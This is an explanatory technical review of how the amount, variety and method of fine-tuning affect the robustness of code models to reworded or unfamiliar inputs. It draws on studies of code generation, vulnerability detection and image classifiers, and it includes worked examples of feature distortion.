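The same study also tested seven public models that other developers had fine-tuned on records of AI agents fixing real software issues. These models had made large gains on SWE-bench, a benchmark built from such issues, nearly half of which come from Django. On the three Django tasks and LiveCodeBench, 18 of their 28 scores were lower than their base models' scores. Shibaev and colleagues sorted the newly wrong answers on the Django tasks by cause. About 47% came from formatting problems, meaning output that the test program couldn't parse or that had faulty indentation,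 and the rest came from other errors, such as code that ran but failed its tests.

The most extreme case is SWE-agent-LM-7B, which scored 5.9% when asked directly to generate a method, against 52.9% for the Qwen model it was built on. Shibaev and colleagues also ran both models inside an agent program, which gives a model tools for exploring the code and ten steps to finish. In that setting, the fine-tuned model scored 24.5% and the original scored zero. Either model can appear incapable when the test uses an unfamiliar format. This makes it more plausible that the base models in Liu and colleagues' study failed because of the format rather than because a few words had changed.

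Shibaev and colleagues changed the task rather than the wording, so their results don't show whether tuning a model on repair makes it more fragile at repair. The results do show that testing a fine-tuned model only on the task it was tuned for can miss serious losses on other tasks.

### Training on one style of description

The most relevant evidence on how models handle reworded descriptions after narrow fine-tuning comes from Improta, Liguori and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Robustness of AI Offensive Code Generators via Data Augmentation*. They trained three models on a security dataset of 5,900 examples, which pairs English descriptions with assembly code, a low-level language close to what a processor runs. Two models, CodeBERT and CodeT5+, were pre-trained on code, while the third, a plain sequence-to-sequence network, had no pre-training.

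At test time, Improta and colleagues either replaced words in a description with near-synonyms or left words out. They then checked whether the models' code still did what the original description specified.

| Model | Original descriptions | Words replaced | Relative drop | Words left out | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network without pre-training | 65% | 51% | 22% | 33% | 49% |
| CodeBERT | 69% | 49% | 29% | 32% | 54% |
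| CodeT5+ | 69% | 42% | 39% | 37% | 46% |

The results for replaced words are better evidence of brittleness than those for omitted words, because leaving words out can remove information the answer needs, such as the name of the register (a small storage slot in the processor) that an instruction should use. A person could often recover the name from the preceding line, but these models translated one description at a time. Some of the replacements were also imperfect. In a survey, about 85% of the perturbed descriptions that passed the similarity check scored at least 3 out of 5 for how well they still matched the code.

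Still, a loss of 22% to 39% from synonyms is large. Improta and colleagues attribute it to the training descriptions, which tend to follow a particular style and are often very literal. One model stopped giving the right answer when the test only replaced "subtract" with "deducting". Liu and colleagues' models, which were tuned on clean, varied instructions, lost about 13% on average under a mixture of changes that included typos. The two studies differ in their models, programming languages and scoring, so comparing them can't prove that variety made the difference, but the contrast is in the direction one would expect if it did.

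Pre-training gave little protection here. The network without it had the smallest relative drop when words were replaced, even though it started only four points behind the other two. But the three models were quite different, and their ranking changed when words were removed instead.

The study can't show whether fine-tuning reduced robustness, because it has no results from before fine-tuning. CodeBERT could hardly have produced any, since it can't write assembly code until it is trained to. The study does show that a model can do well on a narrow dataset's own test questions and still fail on many of the same questions when they are reworded.

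### Full fine-tuning or low-rank adapters?

Engineers can fine-tune a model by adjusting all of its weights or by training a small add-on. The most common add-on method is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. It leaves each original table of weights W as it was and learns a correction to it from two much smaller tables, B and A:

adapted weights = W + (α / r) × BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank r limits how complicated the correction can be, and α sets its strength. Liu and colleagues used r = 16 and α = 32. For a 4,096 × 4,096 table, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers, while LoRA with r = 16 learns 131,072, less than 1% as many.

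Liu and colleagues' data can't show whether LoRA, which makes a more restricted change to a model than full fine-tuning, preserves more of its original robustness. Because of limited computing resources, they used LoRA for CodeGen-2B-multi, StarCoderBase-3B and Code Llama, and full fine-tuning for StarCoderBase-1B and DeepSeek-Coder. After tuning on clean data, the mean relative drop was 12.2% for the LoRA configurations and 14.1% for the others. The individual LoRA results range from −4% to 28%, so a two-point difference between averages of different models isn't useful evidence about the method.

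The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, also had to be 50 times as high for Code Llama as for the other models, and Code Llama went through the data five times instead of twice.

The learning rate alone can create an apparent difference between LoRA and full fine-tuning. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compared them on a task unrelated to code, classifying prompts by safety, with 15 training runs for each. At the original learning rates, full fine-tuning was about two points ahead, though the test was inconclusive. With a learning rate chosen separately for each method, LoRA scored 84.45% and full fine-tuning 84.07%, close enough to count as equivalent in the study. The standard deviation of LoRA's scores across runs also fell from 1.99 to 0.65 points. A comparison on perturbed code that used one poorly chosen learning rate could easily make a robust method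 look fragile.

LoRA doesn't prevent the damage that narrow training can do. Shibaev and colleagues used it for all six models they fine-tuned themselves, including the 7B model that learned to complete methods but could then repair almost none.

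## What does the amount of fine-tuning data change?

More fine-tuning data usually makes a code model better at handling perturbed or unfamiliar code. The gains tend to level off, and extra examples add little if they are mislabelled or nearly the same as existing ones. There is little evidence that a larger dataset makes a model more brittle. Larger datasets usually also bring more variety and longer training, so it is hard to attribute the gains to the amount of data alone.

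### Training from scratch on more Java

In *On the Generalizability of Neural Program Models*, Rabin, Bui and colleagues (2020) trained three kinds of network to predict a Java method's name from its body. Two of them, code2vec and code2seq, represent a program as a set of paths through its syntax tree. The third, GGNN, represents it as a graph that also shows how data pass between statements. None of the networks was pre-trained, so the results may not carry over to fine-tuning.

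Rabin and colleagues trained code2vec, code2seq and GGNN on three datasets, which held about 700,000, 4 million and 16 million methods and had 9, 800 and 9,000 training projects. They rewrote the test methods in six ways, such as renaming a variable or swapping two independent statements, and counted how often the predicted name changed. Under all six rewrites, code2vec and code2seq changed their predictions less often after training on the largest dataset than on the smallest. GGNN changed its predictions more often under five of the six, although one of those increases was only 0.1 points.

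Most of these changes were from one wrong name to another. When a variable was renamed, code2vec trained on the smallest dataset changed 55% of its predictions, but only 3.5% of its predictions had been right to begin with. The share of correct names lost is more informative, and it follows from the breakdown that Rabin and colleagues give. For renamed variables, the figures are:

| Model | Predictions changed, 9 projects | 800 | 9,000 | Correct names lost, 9 projects | 800 | 9,000 |
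|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| code2vec | 55% | 47% | 42% | 34% | 27% | 17% |
| code2seq | 57% | 49% | 47% | 31% | 29% | 24% |
| GGNN | 28% | 36% | 32% | 4% | 5% | 5% |

A twentyfold increase in data halved code2vec's losses of correct names, helped code2seq a little and made no difference to GGNN, which lost few at any data size. The network's design mattered more here than the increase in data.

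The comparison between dataset sizes is also rough because each dataset has its own test set, and the smallest dataset's test set comes from a single project. Training length also varied. In an earlier version of the study, *Evaluation of Generalizability of Neural Program Analyzers under Semantic-Preserving Transformations*, Rabin and Alipour (2020) trained code2vec and code2seq for up to 100 passes through the data, but stopped sooner if a model came close to its published score.

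### More perturbed instructions

Liu and colleagues varied the amount of data in actual fine-tuning. They trained their six model configurations on sets between a quarter and three times the size of Evo, their collection of programming instructions, and kept 60% of the examples perturbed throughout. Compared with a set of the original size, they report:

| Size of training set | Relative drop on reworded problems | Accuracy on original problems |
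|---|---|---|
| A quarter or half | 20–40% larger | 15–25% lower |
| Double | 25–35% smaller in four of six configurations | About the same |
| Triple | Mostly no further improvement | Slightly lower in some |

These percentages are relative to a drop that was already small. Doubling the data reduced StarCoderBase-1B's relative drop by 27.4%. If the drop started near the 12% that this model showed after training on fully perturbed data, it would have fallen to about 9%, a difference of roughly one of the 161 test problems.

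The results for tripling the data are also hard to interpret. Liu and colleagues write that tripling slightly reduced both accuracy and the relative drop in three configurations, and they present this as a sign of diminishing returns. Taken literally, though, a smaller relative drop would mean slightly better robustness. They also count CodeGen-2B as a model that kept gaining when the data was tripled, but its relative drop was already about −4% after fine-tuning on clean data, so it had almost nothing left to gain.

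Liu and colleagues propose that the gains stop because "the relative density of informative perturbations decreases" as the dataset grows. The proportion of perturbed examples was 60% at every size, so their explanation could work only if the added perturbations were less informative, for example because most were redundant. The study didn't measure that.

A simpler explanation is that the larger sets contained few or no new tasks. Evo has only 30,087 examples, and Liu and colleagues mention no source for the larger sets except random draws from its perturbed versions. The double-size set of 60,174 examples would then have to repeat many tasks in different wordings. In the triple-size set, the unperturbed 40% would be about 36,000 examples, more than Evo contains, so some would have to be exact copies. Shrinking the dataset does remove tasks, because a quarter-size set can have at most about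 7,500. That would explain why the models lost so much with less data and gained so little from tripling it.

Shorter training may be another reason the models trained on small sets did badly. Each model went through its data a fixed number of times, twice in most cases, and updated its weights after every 16 examples. With two passes, a model made about 940 updates on the quarter-size set, 3,760 on the original and 11,300 on the triple-size one.

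In a separate experiment, Liu and colleagues kept the size fixed and changed the share of perturbed examples from 0% to 100%. They found the best balance at 50% to 70%. Below 30%, robustness improved less. At 90% and above it improved further, but accuracy suffered. Over the whole range, accuracy on the original problems fell by less than five points. (The 60% in the size experiment lies in the recommended range but was not one of the shares they tested.)

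The size of the benefit is uncertain. For Code Llama with 70% perturbed examples, the paper gives the reduction in relative drop as 19.62% in one place and as up to 20 percentage points in another. Code Llama at 32-bit precision had a relative drop of 28% after fine-tuning on clean data, so the new drop would be about 23% if the reduction is a percentage of that drop, or 9% if it is in percentage points. The lower figure seems more likely because the same model's drop was 11% when all its examples were perturbed. Robustness also didn't rise steadily with the share of perturbed examples, and it varied with the random selection of examples.

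### Changing one thing at a time

Enlarging a dataset can change the number of examples, their variety, the number of training updates and the share of perturbed examples all at once. Liu and colleagues varied the share of perturbed examples separately, but their experiment on dataset size changed the number of examples and updates together, and probably the variety of tasks as well.

The number of examples can hardly matter on its own. If the number of updates is fixed, adding an exact copy of every example changes nothing of substance. Extra examples can only help through what is new in them, such as a new task or a new wording of an old one. An experiment could separate these effects by fine-tuning one base model on five datasets:

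| Training set | Different tasks | Examples | Updates | Perturbed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10,000 | 10,000 | 2,500 | 50% |
| Longer training | 10,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 50% |
| More wordings | 10,000 | 20,000 | 2,500 | 50% |
| More tasks | 20,000 | 20,000 | 2,500 | 50% |
| More perturbation | 10,000 | 10,000 | 2,500 | 75% |

The conditions with longer training, more wordings and more perturbation each differ from the baseline in one respect. The longer-training condition matters because some theories predict that long fine-tuning itself harms robustness. The set with more tasks should be compared with the set with more wordings, since both have 20,000 examples. Each model would need several training runs, because a difference of one or two problems could otherwise be luck. The tests should include kinds of perturbation that were absent from training.

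### More variety in the same number of examples

Some studies have made part of this comparison, though they tested models on new tasks, not perturbed ones. *RepoST* (2025) kept the training set at 2,000 functions and found that a model did better when the functions came from 678 repositories than when they came from 221. *Hybrid-Gym* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained coding agents and also found that a wider range of repositories made training more effective. Training on the same repositories that appeared in the test did not increase the gains, so familiarity with the code doesn't seem to explain them.

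Including several solutions to each problem can also make training data more varied. *Verification Limits Code LLM Training* (2025) kept the programming problems fixed and trained models on one, two or five correct solutions to each. Models trained on two or five solutions had higher average accuracy than those trained on one.

How soon the gains run out seems to depend on the task. *Code2LoRA* (2026) trained a network that produces a custom adapter for each repository, using between 10 and 623 repositories with a fixed amount of data from each. Accuracy on unseen repositories rose until about 200 and then stayed flat. (The last 214 repositories were small ones, with a median of 13 usable questions, so they could not have added much anyway.)

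Agents that have to rebuild whole repositories show no such limit so far. In *From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026), a model's score rose from 23.8% without the new training environments to 36.5% with 3,000 of them and 46.4% with 5,577. The paper suggests that the last 2,577 helped because they covered kinds of repository that the smaller sets lacked, but the number and variety of environments grew together, so the experiment can't confirm this.

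The number of examples can limit a model more than their variety does. *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (2024) used only 491 recorded solutions for fine-tuning, and scores rose steadily as more of them were added at random. The paper concludes that more solutions would probably help even if they came from the same repositories and problems. With so few examples, a model may still be learning the basic procedure.

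### Larger collections of vulnerable code

Vulnerability detection is a harder test because a detector has to work on projects it has never seen. *DiverseVul* (2023) trained 11 model architectures on increasingly large collections of C and C++ functions. The smallest collection, CVEfixes, had 168,089 functions. Merging it with four other datasets gave 343,400, and adding the new DiverseVul data gave 523,956. The table shows F1 scores on a random sample from the full collection and on 95 projects held out of training.

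| Model | Random sample: CVEfixes only | Five datasets | With DiverseVul | Unseen projects: five datasets | With DiverseVul |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 12% | 36% | 38% | 6% | 12% |
| CodeT5 Small | 16% | 46% | 45% | 8% | 9% |
| NatGen | 12% | 47% | 47% | 10% | 9% |
| Mean of all 11 | 12% | 37% | 38% | 6% | 9% |

Fine-tuning on five datasets instead of one tripled the mean score on the random sample. Part of this gain probably arose because the larger training set included the collections that the test functions came from. Adding DiverseVul made little further difference on this sample, but on unseen projects it improved 10 of the 11 models and nearly doubled CodeBERT's score. Even so, the best detector reached only 12%, which is far too low to be useful.

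Changing the training method improved CodeT5 Small more than adding data did. Vulnerable functions are rare in these datasets, so a detector can keep its training error low by labelling nearly every function safe. When *DiverseVul* gave more weight to mistakes on vulnerable functions, CodeT5 Small's F1 score on unseen projects rose from 9% to 17% with the same data. Adding the DiverseVul functions had raised it by only 1.4 points.

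Detectors may also stop benefiting from more data early. *An Empirical Study of Deep Learning Models for Vulnerability Detection* (2022) trained models on between 1% and 100% of two datasets. On a balanced set of 45,363 functions, the average F1 score was no higher with all the training data than with 10% of it, and most models did well with about 2,300 functions. On a larger set where only about a tenth of the functions were vulnerable, the average rose by 0.16 between 10% and 100%. The models needed roughly 1,000 to 2,000 vulnerable examples in both cases, which suggests that the total number of functions is a poor measure of how much useful training data a detector has.

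Wrong labels are one reason extra data can help less than expected. Most of these collections label a function as vulnerable if a programmer changed it while fixing a security flaw, but programmers often change harmless code in the same edit. In samples checked by hand, *DiverseVul* found that 60% of its own "vulnerable" labels were correct, compared with 25% of BigVul's. *Data and Context Matter* (2025) also traces much of the drop in performance on unseen code to wrong labels, duplicates and imbalance, along with models' limited ability to process long inputs.

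Li, Bui and colleagues (2025) show in *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* that a dataset's apparent size can be very misleading. BigVul had 188,635 pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions, but in 94% of pairs the two versions differed only in spacing. Removing duplicates and contradictions left 10,281 pairs. UniXcoder trained on BigVul scored 0.776 on BigVul's own test functions but 0.519 on BenchVul, a separate test set with verified labels and equal numbers of vulnerable and repaired functions.

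This strengthens the suspicion that the UniXcoder model in *SoK* looked robust on perturbed BigVul functions partly because it was familiar with BigVul.

Li and colleagues then built a cleaner training set, TitanVul. They started with 304,726 candidate pairs from seven public collections and used language models to filter out doubtful ones, which left 38,863. Detectors trained on it scored up to 0.767 on BenchVul. Quality seems to have mattered more than quantity, but TitanVul also resembles BenchVul more closely than BigVul does. TitanVul and BenchVul draw on the same seven collections and are weighted towards flaws that are visible within a single function. The score rose to 0.874 when Li and colleagues added artificial examples of rare flaws. BenchVul contains artificial examples from the same generator, so part of that gain may come from detectors learning the generator's style.

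*An Empirical Study of Deep Learning Models for Vulnerability Detection* found no benefit from training on a wider variety of projects. It trained models on either 76,000 functions from the Chrome browser or 76,000 from about 50 other projects, then tested them on further projects. Five of the six models had a higher median score after training on Chrome alone. This contradicts the results from code generation, but poor labels may also explain it. The functions came from BigVul (which the study calls the MSR dataset), and if most of the "vulnerable" labels are wrong, functions from more projects may just add more kinds of error.

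### A few examples from the right project

A company that wants to use a model on its own code may have only a handful of solved examples. In *Exploring Distributional Shifts in Large Language Models for Code Analysis*, Arakelyan, Mao and colleagues (2023) tested how much such examples help. They fine-tuned CodeT5, with 700 million parameters, on 8, 16 or 32 JavaScript functions, and gave the much larger Codex up to 8 in its prompt. The examples came either from the repository being tested or from another chosen at random. The models had to summarise functions or write them from a description. The researchers scored the summaries with BLEU and the code with CodeBLEU, a version that also compares program structure.

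| Model and task | 8 random examples | 32 random | 8 from the test repository | 32 from the test repository |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5, summaries | 4.4 | 5.8 | 12.7 | 16.8 |
| Codex, summaries | 6.8 | not tested | 19.0 | not tested |
| CodeT5, code | 14.2 | 14.7 | 16.2 | 18.6 |
| Codex, code | 17.5 | not tested | 24.6 | not tested |

For code summaries, eight examples from the target repository helped far more than 32 from elsewhere. Some of this advantage must come from matching house style, since BLEU gives a higher score to summaries that use the same words as the project's own programmers. For code generation, the source of the examples made much less difference to CodeT5's results.

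Codex, the large prompted model, depended on relevant examples at least as much as CodeT5, the small fine-tuned one. With random examples in place of relevant ones, both lost about two-thirds of their summarization scores. When writing code, Codex lost 29% and CodeT5 lost 12%, though Codex still scored higher.

Arakelyan and colleagues also tried fine-tuning CodeT5 without solved examples from the new project. For each test function, they searched the general training data for the 4, 8 or 32 most similar functions, then fine-tuned the model on all the matches together. This often worked at least as well as using eight solved examples from the project itself. But using 32 matches per function was almost always worse than using 4 or 8, most likely because the extra matches were less similar to the test function. With examples from the project itself, scores kept rising up to 32 examples, the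 largest number tested.

*Why Personalizing Deep Learning-Based Code Completion Tools Matters* (2025) also found that more relevant data helped more, in this case for code completion. For the same amount of training data, examples from the developer who would use the tool helped most, followed by examples from the same organisation and then general code. A small T5 model fine-tuned on an organisation's own code matched a generic one about ten times its size. The benefit of variety in *RepoST* is consistent with this, because the test code there could come from any project. If an engineer knows what code a model will be used on, a small set of similar examples may be the better choice, but few developers have written enough code to provide one.

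## Why might narrow training data make a model brittle?

There are three main explanations, and they can all be true at once. The model may never have been trained on the kind of variation that makes it fail (coverage). It may have learned to rely on surface features that happened to go with the right answer in its training data (shortcuts). Or fine-tuning may have damaged general features that the model learned in pre-training (distortion). Coverage and shortcuts have some direct support from code models. Most of the evidence for distortion comes from image classifiers, and some of it doesn't fit the theory well.

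### Coverage

If coverage explains brittleness, a model handles a variation well when its training data included that variation or something close to it, and more data helps only if it adds variations. The suggestion that Codex handles abbreviated column names because GitHub is full of them is one example.

Image models offer a rough idea of how much sheer quantity helps. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, attacked 36 image classifiers with altered pictures, such as photographs covered by a see-through geometric pattern. The models' training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. For a training set of N images, the average attack success rate roughly followed this line:

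attack success rate (in %) = 55.53 − 3.16 × log₁₀(N)

Ten times as many images therefore lowered the rate by about 3 points, while ten times as many parameters lowered it by 13.4. Going from the smallest training set to the largest lowered it by about 13 points. The models with more data also tended to be larger, so the effect of data alone is probably smaller than the formula implies.

The same study also fine-tuned a classifier on images, half of which carried a geometric pattern. The resulting robustness extended to patterns with a different structure but not to patterns in different colours. This fits the coverage explanation, but it also shows that it is hard to predict which inputs will count as "close" to the training data for a model. A vulnerability detector trained on one kind of code rewrite might fail on another for the same reason.

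### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a surface feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in general. Names are the obvious candidate for a shortcut in code. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026) points out that names correlate with behaviour in ordinary code, so a model that uses them will often predict better, even though consistent renaming doesn't change what the program does. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2022) gives an example where renaming `arr` to `f` makes a model's output wrong, but it also notes that models do worse when they get no information from names. People rely on names too, so using them isn't a mistake in itself.

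More data of the same kind may not help. Suppose that 90% of the functions in a dataset that use the name `buf` are vulnerable. A model can then classify these functions with 90% accuracy using the name alone. With 100 of them, the 95% interval for the true rate is about 83% to 94%. With 10,000, it is 89.4% to 90.6%, so the extra data only makes the shortcut look more reliable. Adding an equal number of `buf` functions from projects where half of them are vulnerable would lower the rate to 70% and make the shortcut less useful.

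This is a little too pessimistic, because 10,000 functions would include about 1,000 exceptions, which might teach a model what really separates safe code from vulnerable code. But many collections of vulnerable functions contain a large share of wrong labels, and a model can't easily distinguish real exceptions from labelling errors.

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Code Understanding*, looked for shortcuts of this kind in code models trained normally on clean data. They searched for names that push a model towards one answer across many inputs, and found that such names were common across 44 combinations of model, task and target answer. Large models such as StarCoder and GPT-3.5 were affected too. The names also transferred between models fine-tuned on the same dataset, which suggests that the dataset was partly responsible. Varying seven training settings made little difference.

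*Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) traces how a language model uses a shortcut internally when it classifies film reviews rather than code. The researchers planted actors' names in the reviews so that a name predicted whether the review was positive. Early layers of the model built up information about the name, and components in later layers used that information to change the answer. The model began to form its answer before it had processed the whole review.

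One remedy is to train on data in which names don't predict the answers. *Syntax-Guided Program Reduction for Understanding Neural Code Intelligence Models* (2022) describes earlier work that retrained code2vec on programs with obfuscated variable names, so that the model had to use the code's structure.

Shortcut learning and gaps in training data coverage can be hard to tell apart. For example, the text-to-SQL models learned the shortcut of joining every table they saw because their training data never included an irrelevant table.

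### How fine-tuning can distort features

The standard account of distortion comes from Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*. They analysed a very simple network with two layers. The lower layer, B, turns an input x into features, and the output layer, v, turns the features into a prediction:

prediction = v · (Bx)

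Suppose the correct answer for x is y, and call the error r = y − v · (Bx). Training reduces r² in small steps. With a learning rate of η, one step makes these changes:

change in B = 2ηr × vxᵀ

change in v = 2ηr × Bx

Now take another input, u, at right angles to x, so that xᵀu = 0. The step changes the features of u by 2ηr × v(xᵀu), which is zero. But the prediction for u is v · (Bu), and v has changed. The same is true of any input at right angles to all the fine-tuning examples. So training changes the features of the fine-tuning data and fits the output layer to them, but the model also applies that output layer to inputs whose features haven't changed.

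An example with two-dimensional inputs shows the damage. Suppose the true rule is y = 3x₁ + 4x₂, and pre-training has produced the single feature B = (0.6, 0.8), which is perfect because multiplying it by 5 gives the true rule. The fine-tuning data contains only the input (1, 0), with the answer 3. Here x₂ could represent something that never varies in a company's own code.

If an engineer freezes B and trains only the output layer (linear probing), then v must satisfy 0.6v = 3, so v = 5. The prediction for the unseen input (0, 1) is then 5 × 0.8 = 4, which is correct.

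Full fine-tuning trains both layers. Here v starts at 0, and b₁ is the first number in B. Each very small step adds the same amount, 4ηr × vb₁, to both v² and b₁², so b₁² − v² stays at 0.36. Training stops when vb₁ = 3. Solving these two equations gives v ≈ 1.68 and b₁ ≈ 1.78, while the second number in B is still 0.8.

| | v | B | Prediction for (1, 0); correct answer 3 | Prediction for (0, 1); correct answer 4 |
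|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | (0.6, 0.8) | 0 | 0 |
| Output layer only | 5 | (0.6, 0.8) | 3 | 4 |
| Both layers | 1.68 | (1.78, 0.8) | 3 | 1.34 |

Both methods fit the fine-tuning data perfectly, but full fine-tuning gets the unseen input badly wrong. Stopping training at another point doesn't solve the problem. The prediction for (0, 1) would be right only if v reached 5, but by then b₁ would be about 5.04 and the prediction for (1, 0) would be 25.2 instead of 3.

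Kumar and colleagues prove a general version of this for two-layer linear networks. If the pre-trained features are good and the output layer starts at zero or at random, full fine-tuning has some error on unfamiliar data throughout training. Linear probing does much better on such data when the features are good enough. In the example, fine-tuning would do no damage if v started at 5, because there would be no error to correct. This suggests training the output layer first and then fine-tuning the whole network.

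In this example, another thousand training examples of the form (2, 0) or (3, 0) would leave the prediction for (0, 1) at 1.34, but adding (0, 1) with its correct answer would fix it. Varied data therefore helps with distortion, much as it does with coverage. The prediction for (0, 1) improves during training, from 0 to 1.34, though by much less than with linear probing, so the example doesn't show that longer training does more damage. Experiments are needed to tell whether extra updates make a real network worse.

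### Does distortion happen in real networks?

Kumar and colleagues tested the theory on ten shifts in image classification. In one, a model trained on sketches and then had to classify photographs, clip art and paintings of the same objects. The average accuracies were:

| What was trained | Familiar kind of image | Shifted images |
|---|---|---|
| Output layer only | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| All layers | 85.1% | 59.3% |
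| Output layer first, then all layers | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Full fine-tuning did worse than linear probing on eight of the ten shifts, including by 24 points on the sketch test. The two exceptions were test sets designed to closely resemble the training data. The training sets ranged from about 20,000 to over a million images, so small training sets don't explain the pattern. When the shifted test data was used to choose the best time to stop training, full fine-tuning rose only to 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for linear probing.

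Measurements inside the network support the theory less strongly. In one animal classification task, fine-tuning moved the features of familiar images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of shifted images by 0.0167. The features of shifted images moved less, as predicted, but still 89% as far. In the linear model, the features of a completely unfamiliar input don't move at all. Training the output layer first reduced both distances to about 0.001, which fits the theory better.

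The theory applies most directly to small code classifiers. An engineer who fine-tunes CodeBERT to find vulnerabilities adds a new output layer and trains it together with the rest of the model. A code generator such as Code Llama keeps its pre-trained output layer, so this source of damage should be weaker.

### Robustness that rises and then fades

Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, followed image models through every pass of fine-tuning. Their measure was effective robustness, which is a model's accuracy on shifted data minus the accuracy that a curve, β, predicts from its ordinary accuracy. They fitted β to the results of many standard models:

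β(a) = logit⁻¹(m × logit(a) + c), where logit(a) = ln(a / (1 − a))

The fit gave m = 0.8318 and c = −0.4736 for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and CIFAR-10.1, a later set collected to resemble it. A model with 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10 should therefore get about 79.5% on CIFAR-10.1, and a model with 95% should get about 87.8%. If a model scores 90% and 82% halfway through fine-tuning, and 95% and 88% at the end, its effective robustness falls from 2.5 points to 0.2, even though its accuracy improves on both sets.

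Andreassen and colleagues found that the effective robustness of pre-trained models generally rose during fine-tuning, peaked, and mostly disappeared by the end. Models that started from random weights never had much. The peak was higher for larger models and for models pre-trained on larger and more diverse datasets. Some effective robustness remained at the end on two test sets with bigger distribution shifts, one of which contained paintings, toys and other renditions.

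As effective robustness fell, the pre-trained model lost its advantage over ordinary models with the same accuracy. But its accuracy on the shifted data kept rising, so a user would still have preferred the final model.

Distortion doesn't explain this very well. CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned to match images with captions, had high effective robustness when it classified images without further training. A version that kept CLIP's features fixed and trained only a new output layer had none. Another experiment tested whether forgetting was the cause. A model was pre-trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and then fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, which reduced its accuracy on ImageNet from 69% to 39%. When the researchers mixed ImageNet pictures into the fine-tuning data, accuracy on ImageNet stayed at 63%, but effective robustness did not improve.

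More training data seems to improve effective robustness only if it comes from a different source. Andreassen and colleagues note that, in an earlier study, training on random subsets of ImageNet of different sizes had no effect on effective robustness. The choice of examples also made a difference. Fine-tuning on the 5,000 hardest pictures in CIFAR-10 led to more effective robustness than fine-tuning on the 5,000 easiest, but both sets gave lower final accuracy than 5,000 random pictures.

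### Do models with the most pre-training lose the most?

If fine-tuning damages what a model learned in pre-training, a model that learned more has more to lose. Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification*, report an extreme case. They used eight variants of ImageNet, including sketches, cartoons and corrupted photographs. They fine-tuned each model on one variant, tested it on the other seven, and repeated this for all eight. For four models with the same architecture, the average accuracies on the variants they hadn't been fine-tuned on were:

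| Main pre-training data | Images | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K | about 1.3 million | 42.7% | 44.0% |
| ImageNet-21K | 14 million | 57.8% | 52.3% |
| OpenAI's internal collection | 400 million | 60.6% | 22.6% |
| LAION-2B | 2 billion | 61.5% | 23.4% |

The two models with the most pre-training data started out as the most robust and ended up far behind the other two.

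The strongest objection to this finding comes from the same paper. The fine-tuning above used a common recipe for ImageNet classifiers. With a different optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the weights) and a learning rate a hundredth as high, the LAION-2B model lost only 4.8 points instead of 38.1, and it still learned the fine-tuning images almost perfectly. OpenAI's model lost 5.7 points, and the models pre-trained on ImageNet stayed within three points of where they had started. The models with the most pre-training data still lost the most, but the LAION-2B model would now average about 57% on the other variants, compared with about 44% for the ImageNet-1K model, which reverses the practical conclusion.

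The collapse was also limited to models pre-trained by matching images with captions, and didn't occur in models that had learned from labelled images. In a separate test of caption-trained models, the loss grew from 7.3 points with 100 million pre-training images to 23.8 with 400 million and 33.0 with two billion.

Work by Mai and colleagues (2024), which Hwang and colleagues discuss, suggests another possible reply. When fine-tuning covers only some categories, a model's accuracy on the missing ones can fall because its scores for them are badly calibrated, even though its features are still good. This could account for part of the loss, since some of the ImageNet variants have only 200 of the 1,000 categories. It can't account for all of it, because the LAION-2B model also lost 32 points on sketches after fine-tuning on ordinary photographs from all 1,000 categories.

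Kumar and colleagues' theory doesn't explain the collapse either. The four models in the table already had trained output layers, and retraining those layers before fine-tuning the rest reduced the LAION-2B model's loss only from 38.1 to 37.1 points. Hwang and colleagues also found that one part of the network changed an unusual amount, but freezing it increased the loss to 50.1 points.

The amount of fine-tuning data had opposite effects on different models. Fine-tuning harmed a LAION-2B model most when it used only a few images per category, and larger sets did less harm. For models pre-trained on labelled images, accuracy on the other variants slowly declined as the fine-tuning set grew. Only the second pattern fits the idea that more updates cause more damage.

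### What happens inside code models?

The experiments on distortion so far all used images. Some studies have used probes to look for similar changes in code models. A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of a program, such as whether a variable has been declared, from a model's internal features. The researcher trains the probe without changing the model. If the probe does worse after the model is fine-tuned, the information has become harder to extract.

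Shi, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Efficient Fine-tuning of Pre-trained Code Models*, probed UniXcoder before and after fine-tuning it to search Python code:

| What the probe had to judge | Random features | Pre-trained | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of each token, such as name or operator | 76.14 | 99.98 | 99.95 |
| Whether a syntax tree belongs to the code | 64.70 | 95.60 | 95.10 |
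| Which programs solve the same problem | 46.10 | 73.25 | 71.55 |
| How many branching paths the code has | 34.80 | 89.80 | 62.20 |

Most of the information survived fine-tuning, but the pre-trained model lost half of its advantage over random features on the branching structure of the code. Shi, Wang and colleagues suggest that code search depends mainly on names, syntax and meaning, so fine-tuning did little to preserve information about branches.

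They also compared the features of each layer before and after fine-tuning on five tasks. The lowest nine of the twelve layers stayed similar, and only the top two changed greatly. Freezing the bottom nine layers therefore barely affected performance. On code search, the frozen version scored 0.718 on a measure of how high the right result ranks, against 0.720 for full fine-tuning. If distortion makes code models brittle, the frozen version should do better on perturbed code, but they tested only on unperturbed code.

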